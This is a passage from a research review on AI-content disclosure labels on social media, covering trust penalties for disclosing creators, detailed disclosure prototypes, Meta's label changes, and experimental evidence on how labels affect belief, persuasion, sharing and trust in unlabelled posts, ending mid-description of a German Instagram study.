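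Schilke and Reimann think disclosure makes someone's work seem less legitimate, meaning less proper or appropriate for the setting. Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides this loss of legitimacy into three concerns: whether the person works in the usual way, whether they are committed to the job, and whether the result reflects their own judgement. In their experiment, disclosure made people doubt all three. The doubt about commitment resembles the loss of perceived effort that Carney and colleagues found on social media. The concern about what is usual should fade as more people use AI, but the other two need not. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

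Some disclosures may reduce trust less than others, or not at all. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that some AI disclosures did not create a conflict between openness and trust. In crowdfunding, *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that people were much more willing to pledge money when a disclosure seemed authentic than when it didn't (an average rating of 4.3 against 2.7), and that they thought the creator more competent. That experiment compared one disclosure with another, so it doesn't show that an authentic disclosure does better than no disclosure.

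### Disclosing or being found out

A creator who says nothing avoids the penalty only while nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. People who disclosed it themselves were trusted more than those who were exposed, but less than those who kept quiet and escaped notice. On this evidence, Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may be the better policy.

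The finding that creators lose more trust by being exposed than by disclosing is a reason to disclose only where exposure is reasonably likely. Suppose a creator loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing. If she cares only about her audience's trust, disclosing is better only when the chance of exposure is above one half. If she loses four times as much, the threshold falls to one quarter. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), which models this choice mathematically, also includes an extra loss of trust for creators whom the platform catches.

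It is also uncertain how well the comparison carries over from workplaces to social media. Clients depend on the judgement of the designer they pay, and students depend on the judgement of the professor who grades them. Someone watching a ten-second comedy clip doesn't depend on its creator, and may not care whether the creator disclosed the AI use or someone else exposed it. The weather creator's position is closer to the professor's because her followers rely on her to tell them what is happening. If a local newspaper revealed that her flood footage was AI-generated, they would have reason to doubt her real footage as well.

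A creator whom a platform catches not disclosing AI content can lose more than viewers' trust. At the start of December, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* that Meta would reduce the reach of Facebook and Instagram creators who don't disclose realistic AI content. A label applied by the platform also mildly exposes the creator if viewers can see that the creator didn't apply it, as they can on Instagram and TikTok. Viewers can't see this on YouTube, so a creator caught by YouTube may lose no more of their trust than one who disclosed.

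## How creators judge what to declare, and more detailed forms of disclosure

Creators willing to disclose AI use still leave some of it undeclared, often because they don't think it counts. LeeYouk and Karahalios of the MIT Media Lab interviewed two creators and four viewers while designing *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a prototype social media feed with unusually detailed disclosures. One creator made finance and economics posts for an Instagram magazine and used generative fill, which adds AI-generated material to part of a picture, to make images fit the layout. The creator considered these edits minor and had not declared them.

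The same creator worried that people who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. This worry is hard to separate from the belief that an edit is too minor to declare, because someone who expects to lose viewers by declaring an edit has a motive to regard it as minor, and may do so sincerely. After discussing how people could misuse routine edits, the creator had second thoughts about exempting them.

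### Edits that creators overlook

One social media platform reported that many of its creators didn't know they had done any AI editing that would trigger a label, according to Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*. A disclosure switch can't solve this problem, because even honest creators can't declare AI editing they don't know about.

Most of these omissions probably do little harm. Another organisation told Partnership on AI that most AI-edited posts on a platform contained only cosmetic or artistic changes, which platform rules largely exempt. The finance creator's edits are harder to judge because designers routinely extend photographs to fill a page, but the added part shows something that no camera recorded.

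Other creators know they used AI but can't tell whether the rules cover it. For a 2026 master's thesis, *AI Disclosure Semantics in Visual Design*, Medina Galán read three Reddit threads in which creators argued about labels. They asked whether colour correction, image resizing or automatic mastering of a song would require one. Some expected platforms to label everything to avoid legal risk, while others thought vague rules and hostility to AI would lead people to disclose nothing. Their questions about colour correction are reasonable, though people who post in such threads probably have stronger feelings about AI than most creators do.

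### Mixed work and fair credit

A yes-or-no label suits a picture that AI made from a one-line prompt better than one where the creator sketched the scene, generated parts of it and repainted them. Medina Galán asked photographers, digital artists and other creators to think aloud about labels such as "AI-Generated", "AI-Assisted" and "Co-created". They worried most that an ambiguous label would erase their credit for the idea, which they considered essential to their identity as creators.

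The other creator LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed, a new media artist, had seen something similar happen to a fellow artist, who faced a backlash for using AI to calibrate the colours of an animation. The AI label overshadowed everything else the artist had done.

People also disclose AI use because they care about credit. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) asked people about tasks such as writing emails, and found that those most willing to disclose AI use wanted to attribute the work correctly. One respondent would mention that AI had done almost all of a piece because "otherwise I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve". Those least willing feared judgement. One of them said about disclosing, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

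If social media creators think the same way, a single AI label would lead honest creators to disclose fully generated posts more readily than mixed ones, even when both could mislead viewers. They can use the label to avoid taking undue credit for posts they did little to make, but they lose credit they deserve when they label posts they mostly made themselves.

Expecting a label can also change how people work. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes two experiments in which participants made pictures with an image generator. When they expected their AI use to be disclosed, most left the creative work to the tool because they feared that audiences wouldn't recognise their contribution. The pictures then showed less human creativity, and audiences noticed this whether or not they saw a label. Creators with followers and a style of their own have more reason to stay involved than participants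 in an experiment, but the result suggests that a label that omits human work can discourage people from doing it.

Some creators respond by writing their own disclosures. Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Adding an AI Disclosure to My Site* (April 2026) criticised YouTube's label for not telling viewers whether AI had made the visuals, the audio or the writing, and concluded that creators had to "take matters into their own hands". YouTube's newer wording, "Made with AI", doesn't specify this either. Gao and colleagues found that only eight of the 14 platforms with disclosure rules for users offered a labelling system, so creators on the other six had to use their own words.

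### "Made with AI" on real photographs

Meta found in 2024 that a single label could poorly describe work made only partly with AI. In May it began adding a "Made with AI" label to posts whose creators had declared AI use and to images where it detected industry-standard AI signals. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

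Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reported that the photography site PetaPixel had shown that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it. On 1 July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". It acknowledged that retouching tools could leave the same signals in a file as image generators, and that its labels had not always matched people's expectations.

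The new wording was fairer to photographers because it no longer described their pictures as made by AI. But it also replaced a clear statement about fully generated images with a vague one. A viewer who saw "AI info" on a realistic flood scene could not tell from those words whether AI had invented the flood or removed a speck from the sky, and tapping the label might not help.

Very few people tapped Instagram's AI label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users tapped or otherwise interacted with it about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 displays. On about 96% of the labelled Instagram posts that people saw, nobody interacted with the label. These figures understate curiosity somewhat, because Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on the screen, and someone who already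 knows what it means has no reason to tap it again. Even so, any detail that viewers have to open will reach only a small share of them.

Meta could have chosen clearer labels. For *AI-Generated or AI-Modified?* (2025), Jung, Hua and colleagues held focus groups with 14 social media users. Medina Galán reports that audiences in that study and in Rae's experiment found both "Made with AI" and "AI info" ambiguous about the human contribution. They preferred "AI-modified", which implied that AI had changed something a person made, and "AI-generated" for work that came entirely from AI. Using both terms would have helped the photographers while still distinguishing generated images from retouched ones, although Meta would still have needed to know which images belonged in each group.

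Renaming the label also did not fix a second unfairness. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), Photoshop users were still more likely to be labelled than people who used image generators such as Stable Diffusion, because not every tool adds the signals that Meta looks for. Photographers also seem to have a reason not to declare small edits, since Meta now labels declared edits more visibly than those it only detects.

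### Recording what AI did

As AI becomes part of ordinary editing, viewers will learn less from being told that someone used it. Meta expects AI to be embedded in much or most of what people see online, and Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* concludes that disclosing only that AI was used is imprecise. It recommends separating edits that change what a picture means from those that only change how it looks, though it acknowledges that a complete definition is unlikely. For instance, correcting a photograph's colour usually changes only how it looks, but changing a politician's skin colour also changes what the picture means.

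LeeYouk and Karahalios instead let creators record how they used AI. In *Unspectacular Feed*, a creator who says AI was involved in a post must choose from a list of techniques, such as removing an object, extending a scene beyond the frame or simulating an event. She can also add her purpose, the model, a summary of the prompt, the original image and a link to the chat where she generated the picture, and she can outline the part that AI changed.

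Suppose the weather creator photographs a real street and uses AI to add floodwater, to show what a storm surge could do. Viewers can't tell from an "AI info" label whether the street is real. In the prototype, she could attach the original photograph, outline the added water and explain that the image illustrates a forecast. Viewers could open this record from the post, or switch on a mode that blurs the water and displays her explanation over it. The blurred version is also the default when someone shares the post, so that the explanation stays with the picture.

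The system also checks on the creator. An automated detector flags posts that may contain undeclared AI content, and each profile shows the percentage of the creator's posts that involved AI and the percentage she disclosed. LeeYouk and Karahalios hope that a long record of disclosure will come to help a creator's reputation.

### The records that creators filed

To test the system, LeeYouk and Karahalios asked 15 creators to play the editor-in-chief of an Instagram magazine covering the conflict between the United States and Iran. Each creator published three pictures and had to disclose AI use in all of them. The pictures were a fully AI-generated image of an airstrike that had not happened, a viral image of uncertain origin showing a damaged radar site, and a photograph of graves that a reporter had enhanced with AI. Emails from fictional reporters explained how and why they had used AI.

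The 15 creators often described the same picture differently in their 45 records. For the airstrike picture, nine chose "scene simulation", the technique that best fits an invented event. Two chose visual enhancement, which would suggest that the picture was based on a real one, and two chose scene extension. One creator selected audio cleanup for all three posts, although none had any sound. Only six creators marked nearly the whole airstrike picture as AI-generated. Three marked part of it, and six marked nothing.

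The supporting material had errors too. Three creators attached a chat link to the radar image, although the researchers had supplied none for it, and all three links belonged to other pictures. One creator wrote "removed excavators" for the graves but left out a colour change that the prompt had also requested.

Some of these mistakes may have occurred because the creators were describing other people's edits from an email. They would presumably remember their own work better. But they could consult a written account of each edit, which a creator posting a week-old picture may not have, and they had nothing to gain by getting it wrong. More detailed forms also give creators more chances to make honest mistakes.

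The free-text fields worked better in some respects. Creators gave a reason for using AI in 30 of the 45 records. In six of the 15 records for the radar image, they warned that its origin was uncertain, which they could not have conveyed by choosing from the list of techniques. When creators chose what to display over the altered region, they picked the purpose alone in 33 records and the technique alone in two.

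### Approving of a disclosure without trusting the picture

Another 15 people looked through a feed of nine posts about the conflict: three with fully generated images, three with AI-edited images and three with original images. They rated how comfortable they were with each post's disclosure and how much they trusted that its image was authentic.

Viewers who approved of a picture's disclosure did not always trust the picture. In 26 of the 135 pairs of ratings, a viewer gave the disclosure a high score (4 or 5 out of 5) and the picture a low one (1 or 2). Ten of the 15 viewers did this at least once. An image of a world leader that was declared as AI-generated averaged 3.5 for its disclosure and 1.7 for authenticity. One viewer trusted AI-generated content less "even if it's proactively disclosed by the publisher".

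This is a reasonable response to an invented picture, and the system would have failed if a good disclosure had made the airstrike seem authentic. But creators may be disappointed that even the most careful record can win approval for their honesty and still lower trust in what they posted. One viewer trusted the graves post a little less after learning about edits that seemed unnecessary. More encouragingly for creators, 11 viewers said the information in the profiles helped them assess a creator's reputation.

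The study can't show how many people would read these records in an ordinary feed. The viewers had a checklist with an instruction to open the disclosure history, whereas Instagram users in 2024 almost never opened a much shorter label. LeeYouk and Karahalios also didn't compare the same posts with and without the detailed record.

### How much detail helps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, compared labels with different amounts of detail. They showed 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, six AI-generated images with one of three labels. The basic label read "AI-generated". The second added a short description of the image and the name of the model, and the most detailed also warned that the image might not accurately represent real events.

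On a five-point scale, participants rated the fullest label about 0.7 points higher than the basic label for clarity and 1.1 points higher for informativeness. The amount of detail didn't significantly affect whether they would like, share or comment on an image, or how believable they found it. Because every AI image had a label, the experiment can't show whether labelling itself reduces engagement or believability. It does suggest that creators who have already decided to disclose can give a fuller explanation without getting fewer likes than they would with a short label.

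News readers reacted less favourably to detail. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports an experiment in which 34 people read short articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI use, or a detailed paragraph. The paragraph listed what AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet after 50% of sessions with no disclosure, 44% with one line and 28% with the paragraph. The paragraph also reduced trust in lifestyle articles, though not in political ones. Yet 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed version.

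These subscription figures are uncertain because only 16 readers saw the single line and 18 saw the paragraph, and the session with no disclosure always came first. The content of the disclosures may also explain why the two experiments differ. Chen and colleagues added facts about the image and the model without attributing more of the work to AI, but the news paragraph revealed more AI involvement than the single line. For lightly edited articles, the line mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have been reacting to the additional AI use rather than the length of the explanation.

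### Time, prompts and false reassurance

Detailed records take time. The median creator in the *Unspectacular Feed* study spent about 17 minutes in the app, including waiting and pauses, on a task with three posts. Seven of the 15 creators found the process time-consuming, although 11 thought the effort added credibility. Eight said such detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI. That would suit viewers who want less AI content, but creators on a real platform could also save the time by not disclosing their AI use.

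Disclosing prompts raises separate concerns. The new media artist considered prompts creative work that belonged to their writer, and one viewer feared that others would misuse published prompts. In the main study, 13 creators were comfortable sharing prompts and chat logs, but this material came from the fictional reporters. Even so, seven worried about other people reusing prompts. A short summary avoids most of this problem, and viewers rarely need the exact prompt to understand that an event such as a flood is invented.

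The more serious risk is that a full record looks as if someone has checked it. In *Unspectacular Feed*, the detector detects only whether AI was involved, so it can't catch a creator who names the wrong technique or outlines the wrong region. In the researchers' own test, it caught 73 of 100 fully generated images but only 35 of 100 edited ones. Most undeclared edits would therefore appear under the notice "No AI involvement detected", which viewers could easily take as confirmation that a picture is untouched. The study didn't test this, because the only AI images it showed viewers were ones the detector had flagged. A creator could also deliberately admit a small edit to hide a large one.

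Many of the news readers suggested a compromise, a short disclosure that is always visible and that readers can tap to see the details. Eight of the 11 who preferred the single line wanted something like this. Since hardly anyone taps, the visible line has to contain whatever viewers most need to know, and a creator is better placed than a platform to write it. The weather creator knows that the flood never happened and can say so in the caption, while a platform that finds an AI signal in the clip can warn only that the scene may not be real.

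## What a label does to belief in the labelled post

A picture or video is authentic if it records something that happened. An AI label bears directly only on authenticity, not on whether the post's claim is true. Suppose the weather creator captions her generated flood clip to say that forecasters expect a storm surge in the town on Friday. The clip isn't authentic, but the caption is true if the forecasters did issue that warning.

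Researchers have used at least four outcomes to judge whether AI labels "work": whether viewers think the media are real, whether they believe the claim, whether the post changes their opinion, and whether they would share it. A label can affect one of these without affecting the others. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they measure different outcomes.

### Whether viewers think it is real

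AI labels have their clearest effect on perceived authenticity. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels, ranging from "AI-generated" to "False".

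In the second experiment, 4,356 people rated how credible the image itself was. Labels lowered that rating by 0.34 standard deviations on average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person who saw a label would find the image less credible than about 63% of those who saw none did. Two experiments with AI-generated videos, *From AI labels to trust* and *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, also found that a label made the videos seem less authentic, but neither found a direct effect on trust or willingness to share.

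Some viewers don't believe the label. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed viewers a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe, and told some of them beforehand that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the first experiment, 69% of the warned viewers believed it was a deepfake, and in the second, 82% did. In a third, which used a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, 60% did.

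Viewers who accepted that a video was fake more often cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, than the warning. That is a little worrying for anyone relying on labels, because visible defects become rarer as generators improve. But the warning did have some effect of its own. When Clark and Lewandowsky put it on a genuine video, viewers became more inclined to think that video was fake.

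### Whether they believe the claim

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked people whether they believed the post's claim, after an unrelated task meant to take their minds off the label. In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance.

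The second experiment separated the process label from the harm label. Some people read that AI had generated the image, some read that the image "could mislead people", and some read both. On average, mentioning AI lowered belief in the claim by 0.18 standard deviations, and mentioning the risk of misleading people lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered it by 0.34 compared with no label. So disclosing that AI had generated the image reduced belief about as much as an explicit warning did.

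People also said that they had used the process label in this way. In the second experiment they rated "AI-generated" as *more* helpful than "Misleading" for working out whether the content was true or false. (In the first it had come last on the same question, behind "False" and the others, so the ranking isn't stable.)

Believing a labelled post less can be reasonable. If someone posts a picture as proof that an event took place, and AI made the picture, it doesn't prove the event happened. Every post in these experiments was misleading, so viewers who believed a post less were closer to the truth. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether viewers got better at spotting falsehoods or just became more doubtful about anything with a label.

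*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, participants saw 16 news headlines, half true and half false, in versions written by people or by ChatGPT. Some carried the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

The label lowered the perceived accuracy of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, about equally for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines also lost credibility when Altay and Gilardi deliberately mislabelled them as AI-generated. Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, so the label cancelled nearly all of that advantage.

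The AI label had a small effect. Participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, a difference about six times the label's effect. They evidently did not take "AI-generated" to mean "False". Across accuracy and sharing together, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling false headlines as "False" lowered them by 9.33.

Altay and Gilardi suspected that readers marked down true headlines because they imagined the articles had been produced without human involvement. In their second experiment, they gave some participants one of three definitions of the label. One group read that a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and that AI had only improved its clarity and style. Another read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. A third read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

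The label had no significant effect in the first two groups. In the third, it lowered ratings by about as much as it did among people who received no definition. Readers therefore seem to assume full automation when the label isn't defined. A creator who used AI to tidy her script has a good reason to say so, because "AI-generated" alone probably suggests that AI did much more. Explaining how AI was used helps less with the flood clip, since AI generated all of it.

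Most of these participants came from online panels of survey volunteers, who may know more about AI than the public does. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone saw a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half the sample, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The statement lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. That is close to Altay and Gilardi's result, so the loss of credibility for text seems to be real, fairly general and small.

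Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false.

### A study in which false posts gained

One experiment suggests a different effect for false claims. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate eight short science posts in the style of the social network Weibo. ChatGPT wrote all eight, on subjects such as food washing and heart health. Four were correct and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

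The notice lowered the credibility of the correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, much as the other studies would suggest, but it raised the credibility of the false ones. If this holds generally, an AI label on scientific misinformation does the opposite of what lawmakers intend.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people stereotype AI as objective, which could make a false claim sound more factual, and as cold, which could count against a good explanation. They add that Chinese audiences are relatively optimistic about AI. But it's unclear why the first stereotype should dominate for false posts and the second for correct ones, when readers didn't know which posts were false.

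Another possible explanation is that the notice merely made people less sure of themselves, so they moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to choose correct posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. A move towards the middle would lower the ratings of correct posts and raise those of false posts, even if nobody thought that AI is good at science. Lin and Zhang didn't test this explanation.

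The evidence that a label lowers belief in correct posts is stronger than the evidence that it raises belief in false ones. The decrease agrees with Altay and Gilardi's results, and Lin and Zhang found that it was larger among people with more negative attitudes to AI, as we would expect if distrust of AI is the cause. The evidence for the increase comes from four false posts about two topics, and it conflicts with the experiments by Altay and Gilardi and by Wittenberg and colleagues. The increase could still be real for Chinese readers of health advice, and the experiment would be worth repeating with many more posts.

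### Whether it changes their minds

People can doubt a message slightly and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, showed them an AI-written message in favour of it, and asked again. The policy was one of four on which few people have firm views, including paying college athletes and importing prescription drugs. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the third.

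The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Of the people who were told who wrote the messages, 92% believed what they were told. Yet the AI label changed the messages' effect by only an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error makes a change of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. Two points would be a fifth of the messages' average effect, so the label may have had a modest influence, but it did not cancel the persuasion.

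The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, unlike in the headline experiments. This may be because the label called the AI an "expert". Gallegos and colleagues chose that word to match how AI companies describe their models, but no platform's label calls the AI an expert, and neither does a creator who writes "made with AI" in a caption. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so the result applies best to sound arguments from an AI that readers have some reason to respect.

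Wang and colleagues measured belief and opinion in the same people. Their label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in universal basic income, but did not reduce support for it. On its own, this is weak evidence about persuasion, because they didn't ask about support before people read the article, and the article may have persuaded hardly anyone even without the label. But the result fits with Gallegos and colleagues' more direct test.

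Arguments may stay persuasive when labelled as AI-written because readers can weigh them without trusting the author. A reason for paying college athletes, for example, is just as good if a machine wrote it. Health advice depends more on trust, and labels do seem to matter there. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

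### Influence that survives the warning

On this reasoning, a video confession should lose all its force once viewers know it's fake, because it contains no argument to weigh and matters only as a record of what someone said.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that a deepfake video keeps a good deal of its influence even when viewers are warned. Their three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched the video, rated whether the official was guilty and explained why. The table shows the share in the second experiment who thought him guilty and cited the video as a reason. The general warning said only that deepfakes exist, while the specific one identified this video as a deepfake.

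| Video shown | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Another group saw a version where noise covered the incriminating words, and about 10% of them thought the official guilty because of the video. So the specific warning helped a lot, but the deepfake still influenced people far more than a video with no confession. The third experiment gave a similar result, with a fall from 87.5% to 56%.

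Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who were warned and agreed that the video was a deepfake, 28 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of 30 such people did the same with the influencer.

These groups are small, and the set-up may have encouraged the result. The official was fictional, so participants had almost nothing but the video to judge him by. Some may have accepted the confession as true within the story they had been asked to consider. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

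In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) followed up with two experiments of 1,250 people each. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning was blunter than an AI label because it added that the content was "likely to be false". Warned viewers still thought the politician was guiltier than people who had read only the briefing did. When a voiceover also described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, the video lost only about half its effect.

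Spearing and colleagues think this is partly because people dislike an unfinished story. The briefing didn't identify the driver, so someone who discarded the video was left with no culprit. This could apply outside the laboratory, where a deepfake may also be the only answer people have to a question they care about. But the politician was fictional too, and the larger samples don't remove the doubt about how participants understood their task.

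*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier experiments, describes work by Hameleers and colleagues in which deepfakes of politicians worsened people's attitudes towards the politicians, even when people didn't find the video credible. A satirical deepfake of a town's mayor may therefore still worsen viewers' opinion of the mayor, even if its creator labels it honestly.

### Whether they share it

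AI labels have the least effect on sharing. In Wittenberg and colleagues' two experiments, the label "AI-generated" changed people's stated willingness to share a post by −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, neither clearly different from zero. All three labels that didn't mention AI noticeably reduced willingness to share in the first experiment. Altay and Gilardi's AI label lowered willingness to share a headline by 0.12 points out of six, which also isn't clearly different from zero, while a "False" label lowered it by 0.52.

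A false post with a process label may therefore spread nearly as far as one without. People who notice the label will believe the post slightly less, but Wittenberg and colleagues report that some participants missed the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at.

### When the post is accurate

Process labels cause the most trouble for posts that are inauthentic but true. The label on the flood clip corrects anyone who thought the street was under water, as intended. But if it also makes viewers less inclined to believe that a storm surge is coming, it has misled them about something more important. The experiments with true content suggest that some viewers will react this way.

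*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label tells viewers an item's category but gives them no evidence about the item itself. Judging by category can be reasonable. Suppose that 10% of unlabelled posts make false claims and 20% of posts with AI labels do. Viewers who know nothing else about a post would be right to trust it less if it has a label. But a creator whose posts are all accurate then loses credibility because of what other people post, and she can avoid this only by leaving the label off.

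The problem may be worse for creator-applied labels than for labels in general. If a label lowers belief in true and false claims by similar amounts, it makes viewers' beliefs about those claims more accurate only when enough of the labelled claims are false. People who set out to deceive have little reason to declare AI use, so the posts that creators label are probably more accurate than AI posts as a whole, and the labels probably cast doubt mostly on accurate posts. Disclosure still benefits viewers, but mainly by telling them that a scene is invented rather than by helping them judge whether a claim is true.

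Viewers could instead conclude that someone who volunteers the use of AI is less likely to be lying about the rest. None of these experiments shows whether they do. Lin and Zhang's notice said that the content had been detected as AI-generated, Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the platform applied the labels, and Wittenberg and colleagues modelled several of their labels on ones that platforms already used. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether people trust a warning from the creator differently from one by a platform or the police. Without such a test, it's uncertain how much of the loss carries over to self-disclosure.

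Platforms could reduce the confusion by putting harm labels on false posts, as both Wittenberg and colleagues and Altay and Gilardi recommend for misleading AI content. Viewers might then feel less need to guess whether a post is true from a label about how it was made. Lin and Zhang propose adding a notice that nobody has independently verified the information. The notice might make people more careful with false posts, but it would hardly help a creator whose facts are right.

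The weather creator may do better to show where her facts come from. In an American experiment by Toff and Simon, cited by Altay and Gilardi, readers trusted news articles less when a label attributed them to AI, but the drop was much smaller when the article listed the sources the AI had used. She can link to the official storm surge forecast under the flood clip, so that viewers who doubt the pictures can check the warning without relying on her or the AI.

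## What labels do to belief in unlabelled posts

A label on one post can change what viewers believe about unlabelled posts. Viewers who see the weather creator's flood clip marked as AI may assume that an unlabelled clip of the same flood is real footage, even if it is an AI clip that a fraudster posted to collect donations.

Researchers first measured this kind of spillover with fact-check warnings on news headlines. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people a mixture of true and false headlines. One group saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and another saw no warnings. The group that saw warnings found the marked headlines somewhat less credible, as intended, but also found the unmarked headlines somewhat more credible than the other group did. Pennycook and colleagues called this increase the implied truth effect.

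Both effects were small. Pawelczyk and colleagues converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a warning lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by about 0.032, while the presence of warnings raised the perceived accuracy of unmarked headlines by about 0.011. Both effects were larger in a second experiment with more noticeable labels, but the increase for unmarked headlines was still about a third of the decrease for marked ones.

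AI labels could have a similar side effect. First Draft asked early on, in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, whether there would be an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now call it the implied authenticity effect. When some media carry AI labels, people become more likely to think unlabelled media are real. This differs from the implied truth effect, which concerns whether a claim is true rather than where a picture came from.

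### What a missing label should tell a viewer

Some added trust in unlabelled posts is perfectly reasonable. To see how much, let π be the share of posts that AI made and d the share of those posts that carry a label, and assume that nobody labels a human-made post. Labelled posts then make up πd of the feed, and unlabelled posts make up the remaining 1 − πd. AI-made posts without a label make up π(1 − d). Dividing the last figure by the one before it gives the AI share among unlabelled posts:

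π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose that AI made 30% of posts and that 40% of those carry a label. The table works this out for a feed of 1,000 posts, and compares it with what a viewer would conclude if she thought labels covered 90% of AI-made posts. (The percentages are illustrative.)

| | Labels cover 40% (true) | Labels cover 90% (viewer's belief) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 300 | 300 |
| AI-made posts with a label | 120 | 270 |
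| AI-made posts without a label | 180 | 30 |
| All posts without a label | 880 | 730 |
| AI share of unlabelled posts | 20.5% | 4.1% |

If nobody labelled anything, the viewer should put the chance that any given post is AI-made at 30%. Once labels cover 40% of AI-made posts, the chance for an unlabelled post falls to 20.5%. She should therefore trust unlabelled posts somewhat more than before, and that part of the implied authenticity effect is correct reasoning. But she overestimates how many AI-made posts are labelled, so her estimate of 4.1% is only about a fifth of the correct figure.

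The odds that a post is AI-made start at 3 to 7, and a missing label multiplies them by 1 − d, so the result depends heavily on coverage. The correct multiplier here is 0.6, but a viewer who believes coverage is 90% uses 0.1.

Coverage also differs between kinds of post and between accounts. If people who fake disaster footage for money never label it, d is zero for their posts, and a missing label on an appeal for flood donations should not reassure anyone, however honest other creators are. For a single account, d may be 1. If the weather creator labels every AI clip and her followers know it, they can safely take her unlabelled footage as real. It is unclear whether viewers draw such distinctions, partly because experimenters tend to hide who posted what. Pawelczyk and colleagues, for example, blurred the account names and profile pictures.

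Viewers don't know π either, so the same labels can make some of them too trusting of unlabelled posts and others too suspicious. They see only how many posts have labels, 12% in this example, and have to guess what share of AI-made posts are labelled. A viewer who thinks labels cover 90% of AI-made posts will conclude that AI made about 13% of the feed and only 1.5% of the unlabelled posts. One who thinks labels cover 20% will conclude that AI made 60% of the feed, including more than half of the unlabelled posts.

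### How much belief rises

In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts each, most of them about politics. Six posts used real news photographs. The other six used AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. A third of the participants saw no labels. The rest saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. For each post, participants said whether the event in the picture had happened.

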